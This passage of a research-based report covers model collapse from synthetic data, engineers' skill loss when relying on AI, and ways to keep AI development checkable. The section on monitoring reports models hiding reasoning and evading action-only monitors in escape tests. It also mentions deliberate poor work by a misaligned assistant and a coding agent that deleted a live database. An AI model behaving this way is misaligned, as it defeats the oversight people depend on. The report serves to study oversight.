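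The checker need not be perfect. Feng and colleagues studied a simplified problem with two possible labels and unlimited data. If a checker keeps a share φ of the right labels and a share ψ of the wrong ones, training succeeds as long as the share of wrong labels before checking is below

1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

At this limit, the checker keeps equal numbers of right and wrong labels. A checker that keeps 90 per cent of right labels and 10 per cent of wrong ones works on data with up to 90 per cent wrong labels. If it makes the same mistakes as the generator and keeps 70 per cent of the wrong labels, the limit falls to about 56 per cent. Beyond the limit, most of the labels it keeps are wrong, so the new model learns the opposite of the correct labels.

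A more capable model is not always better at checking output. When Feng and colleagues used Llama 2 to write news summaries, using Llama 3 to select among them gave worse results than using Llama 2.

Over many rounds, the checker matters more than the original data. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) found that filtering brings early gains, but the model eventually converges on the knowledge encoded in the checker, including its biases. This is mostly good for mathematics, because a proof checker applies the same rules in every round. A model judge that gives higher scores to a certain style of essay would pull every generation towards that style.

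### Are developers at risk?

Pretraining looks much more like accumulation than replacement. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that developers keep their old data, filter it better over time and add more. Meta trained the first Llama on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that a catastrophic drop in performance is unlikely, but that models will lose some rare content, and nobody knows how much. Schaeffer also co-wrote the 2024 paper on accumulation, so this is not an independent assessment of that paper, but the description of what developers do is hard to dispute.

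A little over half of the K2-Horizon corpus is not labelled synthetic, which gives a rough idea of how much training data is real. If new batches had the same mix, they would fall on the safe side of Turgeman and Tirer's halfway point. The true share of human text is probably lower, because web pages contain unlabelled generated text. But much of the deliberately generated data is safer than the theories assume, because developers base it on real documents and check some of it. Much of it also comes from a fixed teacher model, and *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) proves, for simple models, that a model trained only on generated data need not collapse if its source is stable.

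Post-training is closer to replacement. The datasets are much smaller, recent models generate a large part of them, and developers often make new ones for each release. Narrowing seems most likely in conversation and creative writing, where checkers are weakest. It can happen quickly, as it did with the small Llama model that filled its answers with stock refusals after three rounds.

Released models have become far more capable while developers have trained them on more and more generated text, which rules out the most dramatic predictions. The evidence that their output is narrowing, or becoming less diverse, is much weaker. Schaeffer and colleagues cite four studies from 2024 as signs that diversity is already falling, but do not measure it in released models. ChatGPT's goblins and the wrong answers that models from different companies share are also consistent with narrowing. However,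 none of this evidence separates the effect of training on model output from other causes, such as rewarding every model for the same kind of answer.

The problem could easily go unnoticed in average scores. Suppose a new model's average penalty falls from 2.00 to 1.95 on 99 per cent of human text, but rises from 3 to 5 on the rarest 1 per cent. Its overall average still improves, from 2.01 to 1.98. To detect the decline, a developer would have to set aside human writing from before chatbots became common, group it by how rare its subject or dialect is, and compare successive models on each group.

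## What happens when developers come to depend on their AI systems?

Developers can only notice that a model has inherited errors or lost variety if they have people who can recognise good work and who take the time to look. Staff who use AI every day may lose the ability to recognise good work, or keep it but stop checking. A team may also build its project around one model and then lose access to it.

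### Finishing the task without learning it

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how using AI affects learning in a randomised trial at Anthropic. They gave 52 mostly junior software engineers up to 35 minutes to write two short programs using Trio, a code library for running several jobs at once. None of the engineers had used it before. Half could use a chatbot based on GPT‑4o, which would write the whole solution on request. The researchers told everyone to work quickly and to expect a quiz afterwards, which they would take without AI.

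The engineers with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67 per cent. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill people most need for checking a model's work. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could be chance. The group without AI made more mistakes, and Shen and Tamkin think they learned by fixing them. Six people in that group had full marks on a short earlier test of related ideas, against three in the AI group, which may explain a little of the gap in quiz scores.

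According to Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), the researchers also watched the screen recordings and sorted people by how they had used the chatbot:

| Use of the chatbot | People | Average time (minutes) | Quiz score (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39 |
| Asked a little, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35 |
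| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 22 | 65 |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68 |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86 |

Participants who asked only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything, and scored 26 points higher on the quiz. But participants chose their own approach, and those who asked good questions may have been better programmers to begin with. So although the trial shows that access to the chatbot reduced learning, it doesn't show that asking for explanations would prevent this. The quiz also came straight after the task, so nobody knows whether the gap would last. Anthropic expects coding agents to have a larger effect than this chatbot did, since they do more of the work.

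In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice, from 2018 to 2025, and compared their records with the entry lists of two international contests that ban AI and supervise competitors in person. The results are consistent with qualifying rounds letting through people who use AI alongside practice and excluding those who use it instead of practice. The study is observational, so it cannot rule out other differences between the two groups. Still, it suggests a problem for managers, because two programmers can hand in the same AI-assisted work when only one of them could have found a mistake in it.

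### Do developers still need the skill?

People can also lose skills they already have. Deseret News (2025) describes doctors who used AI during colonoscopies and, once it was taken away, performed worse than they had before they started using it.

For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. On average, respondents used Claude in 59 per cent of their daily work, up from 28 per cent a year earlier. Yet more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work. So they were still supervising most of what Claude did, while getting less of the practice that supervision depends on. Some worried about this, and one engineer said they occasionally did a job by hand to stay sharp, even when they knew Claude could do it.

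In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Li and colleagues trace the problem to Bainbridge's older "irony of automation", in which machines take over the routine work that gives operators practice and leave them to handle the hardest exceptions. By mid-2026, one Anthropic employee had not written any code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks "and I don't understand why".

Others on the staff were unconcerned. One was sure their skills were fading but thought they could get them back if needed. Another objected that worrying about getting rusty assumes programming will one day go back to how it was. Most programmers stopped managing a computer's memory by hand when newer languages did it for them, and few regret it. The comparison is imperfect because programmers still have to read a model's code. They seldom have to read the machine instructions that their own code is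 translated into, because the translating software very rarely makes mistakes. The survey cannot settle the argument, because it was not anonymous and recorded people's feelings rather than measuring their skills.

A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), gives the optimists some support. A model classified about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and counted a session as a verified success if there was hard evidence, such as passing tests, that the user had got what they wanted. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34 per cent of the time and everyone else 29 per cent. Understanding the task mattered more, with novices at the task succeeding in 15 per cent of sessions and people with at least intermediate knowledge in 28 to 33 per cent. When a session ran into trouble, novices reached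 a verified success 4 per cent of the time and experts 15 per cent.

People may be able to forget a good deal about writing code as long as they understand the problem it is meant to solve. This conclusion is less reliable for AI development, where the problem is often how the training code itself works. The expertise ratings are also slightly circular, because the model based them partly on whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, which may reflect how well the session was going.

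### Accepting work that looks right

Developers' skills do not protect them from a model's mistakes if they do not use those skills. Researchers call it *over-reliance* when a person follows a model's incorrect advice. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026), a review of 48 studies, cites an earlier experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, and felt more confident about it.

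Readers can't detect some errors from the finished document alone. Li and colleagues mention a report by the consultancy Deloitte, published by the Australian government, that contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. A university researcher brought it to light by alerting the press. They also cite a finding that in early 2026 about one biomedical paper in 277 referred to a work that does not exist.

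Automated tests can give false reassurance too. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* describes a METR study in which four developers reviewed 296 AI-written changes to software they maintain, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Some had poor style, but others had not fixed the fault. The reviewers were fallible and approved only 68 per cent of the human-written changes that the projects had adopted. After METR allowed for this, the approval rate for AI-written changes was still about 24 percentage points below the test scores. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

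All of these are honest mistakes, but a misaligned assistant could also do poor work on purpose.

People also tend not to check their sense of how much AI helps them. The programmers in METR's early-2025 trial thought they were faster with AI when they were slower. But people can also underestimate the gain. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts that trial with one of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, in which people finished a short, self-contained task 56 per cent faster but estimated the gain at about 35 per cent. A company therefore cannot correct its staff's estimates by subtracting a fixed amount.

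METR (2026) tried to update its result with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the first trial now took 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 per cent less, though both uncertainty ranges included zero. Many developers refused to take part or held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One compared working without it to crossing a city on foot when used to taking an Uber. Because of these missing developers and tasks, METR thinks the true time saving is probably larger than it measured.

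In a separate survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. People may be spending some of the time they save on less important tasks that AI makes easy. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. It could see public work from two, and judged that both had overstated their gains.

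### When a model stops showing its reasoning

People can try to follow how a model reached a result even if they could not have produced it themselves. Chan and colleagues say AI research might be easier to audit than human research, partly because it produces written reasoning and detailed logs.

That advantage is shrinking. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. Pachocki had described the same two trends at OpenAI.

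A reviewer may get a correct-looking answer with no record of how the model reached it. The reviewer can ask for an explanation, but one written afterwards may leave out what produced the answer. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning, like the one Anthropic used on its research agents, may also raise fewer warnings simply because the model is writing less of its reasoning down.

Reviewers can respond by relying more on what a model does, which they can check by rerunning its experiments, reading its code and inspecting its data. But when the institute told models to escape from weak simulated test environments, recent ones more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. The institute concluded that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

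### When a model is withdrawn

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They became available again on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Any outside team using them to write training data or score another model had to stop for 19 days or switch to something else.

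It is unclear whether Anthropic's own staff lost access as well. The Indian Express reports that the company finished training one unreleased model in July and two more by October, so development did not stop for long. But most of the work on the July model could have been complete by June, so these dates are little evidence of what happened that month. Unlike a customer who rents access, a company that holds a model's parameters can at least run it without a supplier.

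Switching models can disrupt a project even when the replacement is just as good. Suppose a model judge gave version 40 of a system 72 points and then became unavailable, and its replacement gives version 41 only 69. The team cannot tell whether the system got worse or the new judge is stricter until the new judge also scores version 40. If version 40 now gets 66, version 41 is an improvement. This check is much easier if the team has kept version 40's outputs. The same problem can arise with less warning when a supplier updates a model without changing its name.

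A team can prepare by recording exact versions and trying out a second model before it needs one. It can also download an open model, which nobody can then take away, though that model may be less capable. The remaining option is to go back to human labour, which is least useful to the teams that have delegated the most.

### Which remedies have people tested?

Li and colleagues propose building *anchors* into AI systems. An anchor is a point where information or judgement enters from outside the system's own records. For example, a reference in a paper's bibliography looks the same whether or not the cited work exists, so a monitor that reads only the paper must give the same verdict in both cases and will be wrong in one. Adding more monitors that read the same paper does not help, because a person or program has to search the literature. Routine checks can be automatic, but they argue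 that people must still set the goal and approve any change to it.

They also calculate how far apart the checks can be. If each step of a job has at least a probability *p* of being right, given that the earlier steps were, then *L* steps in a row are all right with a probability of at least *p*<sup>*L*</sup>. To keep this above a target τ, the longest allowable stretch is

*L* = ln τ / ln *p*, rounded down

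With *p* = 0.95 and τ = 0.5, that is 13 steps. Raising the target to 0.9 cuts it to 2.

Their own illustration, which uses invented numbers, shows why the formula needs care. For a job of 100 steps, with checks that each repair 99 per cent of faulty work, the risk that at least one of eight checks leaves an error is at most 3.8 per cent. With a single check at the end, the risk of a faulty result is at most 1 per cent. Frequent checks look worse partly because the two figures count different failures, and partly because the model assumes that a final check can repair errors across 100 steps as reliably as across 13. A final check also comes too late to prevent irreversible damage, as when a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database. The case for anchors rests on this model and on related experiments. No direct trial has tested whether anchors keep an AI project on course.

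Redoing a sample of work without AI would give people practice and show what the AI contributes. METR's second trial is the closest thing to a test of this, and it shows how easily the sample can become unrepresentative. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take 2 hours by hand and 1.8 with AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. AI saves two-thirds of the time overall, but if the developer keeps the two long tasks out of the sample, the measured saving is only 10 per cent. A company could avoid this by choosing tasks at random and paying people to finish them, but it would have to accept that some would take 20 hours instead of two. No one has tested whether occasional practice of this kind preserves skill.

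Researchers can also write down their methods before they see results, as Shen and Tamkin did with the marking scheme for their quiz. Anthropic's research agents had to do something similar in August, but several other safeguards were in place too, so the effect of this one alone is unknown. The researchers would also have had to fix the number of attempts in advance to stop the agents from resubmitting unchanged methods.

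Outside evaluators have had the most practical use. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. In its autumn 2026 work at Anthropic, METR compared public and private versions of the company's August risk report with other internal data. It concluded that the public version "overall understates" how much development was speeding up, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

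METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free access to their models. Anthropic still had a good deal of control over the evidence. It cut some from the published report and, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, withheld a few items from METR altogether. In return, METR could say that material was missing and whether its conclusions depended on it.

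METR was also asking how fast the models were improving, not whether the staff could still manage without them. Evaluators with employee-like access could examine the staff's dependence directly by picking recent pieces of AI-written code at random and asking the engineers responsible to explain them and find planted faults without AI.
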